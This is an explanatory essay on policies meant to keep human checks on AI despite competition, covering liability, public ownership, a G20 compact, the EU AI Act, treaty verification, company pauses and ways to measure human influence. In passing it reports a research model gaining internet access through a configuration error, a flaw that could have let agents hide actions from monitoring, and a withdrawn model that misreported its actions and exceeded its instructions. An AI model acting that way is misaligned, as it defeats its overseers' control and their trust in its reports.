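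Strict liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, even if they took reasonable care. In the two-lender game, both lenders kept their human checks once dropping them had an expected cost above 3 a year. Unlike a token tax, strict liability costs careful users less than careless ones, and it doesn't require anyone to count tokens or tasks.

But liability only works if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the AI system and sues. A restaurant that a lender wrongly turns down may never learn why. A company also can't pay more than it has. If a start-up worth $1 million has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage, the expected damage is $1 million, but the start-up's expected cost is only $10,000. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would charge for the full risk.

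The EU is extending strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. This liability covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as those from a refused loan.

Liability gives companies a reason to keep human checks only while those checks prevent harm. If an AI system working alone made fewer costly mistakes than one with a tired reviewer, strict liability would give the lender a reason to remove the reviewer.

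### Sharing the gains

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half the stock of the largest AI companies and putting it in a public fund. He estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to the Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). A commission nominated by the president would use the fund's shareholder votes to block decisions that hurt the public.

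The payments would make little difference to competitive pressure. They would come to about 2% of a $50,000 salary, and a lender would still gain as much by replacing its staff. The votes could matter more, because a shareholder with half of every leading AI company would have no reason to want them to race. But half the stock might not carry half the votes. Anthropic's seven founders own about 14% of the company but asked shareholders for 50.1% of the votes, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026).

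Congress would have to pass the plan, which would give great power to whoever chose the commission. The government would also depend on AI companies' profits, which could leave citizens with less leverage over it.

### Binding every rival at once

Nobody can stop every AI company at once the way a stock exchange can stop every trader. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts the group's summit. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public.

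Burnham acted after Britain's AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute said it was highly uncertain about this, but found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

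None of the four aims limits how fast companies build or adopt AI. Independent checks could still help a little. The delay they cause puts a company behind its rivals if it is the only one to submit to them, but not if every company has to.

The Compact needs the approval of the United States and China, and the Trump administration resists international regulation, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of Politico's reporting. A senior figure familiar with the British government's discussions suggested something like a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could set rules for AI sold in its members' countries, but not for what American and Chinese companies do in their own laboratories.

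The G20's record is also discouraging. Turobov's *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (2025) notes that the group's 2019 AI principles were non-binding. According to Mohan's *India's message clear, trade should be trusted* (2025), India's prime minister proposed a global AI compact at the 2025 summit, which the United States boycotted. Leaders would not adopt Burnham's version until the 2027 summit, which International Business Times' *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November. Burnham himself has said the world can't wait that long to act.

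The EU already has a binding law, the AI Act, which will require developers of high-risk systems, such as those that judge people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee and override them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

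When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so companies would face unnecessary costs. It presented the wider package as a way to make European business more competitive. The delay therefore gives some support to Critch's prediction that countries with strict rules will loosen them, but the missing standards were a real problem too.

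### What rivals need to see

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how much checking it can take for rivals to trust an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, and inspectors watched 2,692 missiles being destroyed. Each country also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The Soviet plant made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans could X-ray containers leaving the plant.

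Those inspections ended in 2001. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of building a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed the treaty, was free to build as many such missiles as it liked.

An agreement to limit the training of leading AI models would be easier to verify than a promise that military officers will review every strike. Training such a model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity in buildings that are hard to hide, and inspectors could count the chips and check how companies used them. But anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, and handing a decision to AI leaves no visible sign.

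Inspectors also need deep access. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems this year, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its main safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

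### When one company holds back

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the essay. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that critics called the informal agreement a cartel. Competition law is an obstacle because it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products. The companies also kept releasing models.

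OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, after tightening security and cutting its training systems off from the internet. In an earlier pause, announced in August, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

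OpenAI kept selling AI despite the September pause. On 29 September it launched always-on agents and a cheaper model, having just cancelled a more capable one, GPT-6.1 Astra. Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its instructions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought the cancellation left Anthropic far enough ahead to hold back its own next top models, and urged it to do so.

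There is little sign that rivals gained much from the 11-day pause. Anthropic released a model on 28 September, but had probably planned to anyway. OpenAI had already fallen behind Anthropic before the pause, as Mint's *How OpenAI lost its AI crown* describes. By mid-November both companies had released newer top models, and Artificial Analysis, which tests models, ranked Anthropic's first and OpenAI's second. The pause was too short to show what a company would lose by stopping for six months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases, and those delays may prove a better test.

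Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to go further. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees doubted that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest unreleased models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that it may hold models back even when that is costly, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how widely their colleagues share these fears.

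The staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would ease the pressure on customers to buy each new model, but it would not slow the race between the companies, which could still use their best models to build better ones. Anthropic points out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

A government can also restrict a single company. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but a week later it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

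California could act quickly because the cars drive in public and need the state's permission. It is too early to tell whether Waymo's rivals gained. Many passengers may have switched to human drivers instead, and Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than they do. If that also holds on freeways, a long ban could cause more injuries than it prevents.

### Making human decisions count

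A law could require a person to make certain decisions, such as refusing a benefit or approving a military strike. But the imaginary lender's committee already signs every loan without changing any decision. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 human oversight policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect. A required signature may give the signer formal but not real authority, and make them easier to blame.

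Some European law tries to deal with this. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The postponed parts of the AI Act require organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither rule gives a reviewer more time, so regulators might also have to limit how many cases one person handles.

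People also need a way to carry on without the system. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to test their plans for technical failures every year and to prepare to leave suppliers they depend on for critical work. A bank could satisfy these rules by switching to another company's AI. To preserve human judgement, staff would have to decide real cases without AI during the tests. If a lender with 120,000 applications a year kept ten spare loan officers at $100,000 a year each, the cost per application would rise by about $8. A lender under competitive pressure would probably drop the spare officers unless its rivals also had to keep some.

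Regulators would also need to measure how much influence people have. Suppose an independent panel judges 1,000 of the lender's files without seeing the AI's recommendations, and disagrees with the system on 100 of them. The committee, which does see the recommendations, then decides the same files.

human influence = disagreements the committee settles the panel's way / all disagreements

If the committee agrees with the panel on 60 of the 100, its members are using their own judgement, but if it agrees on only five, they are doing little more than signing off.

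The figure measures who makes the decisions, not whether they are right. If the system turned out to be right in 90 of the 100 disagreements, the board might sensibly want the committee to defer to it more often. A committee could also raise its score by overruling the system on small loans and deferring on large ones, so the regulator would have to choose the files itself and report large loans separately.

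Overseeing AI takes skilled staff, and governments have few. Faivre and Cen report that the US government's centre for AI standards received at most $10 million for 2026. They suggest that a tax on AI could pay for more oversight.
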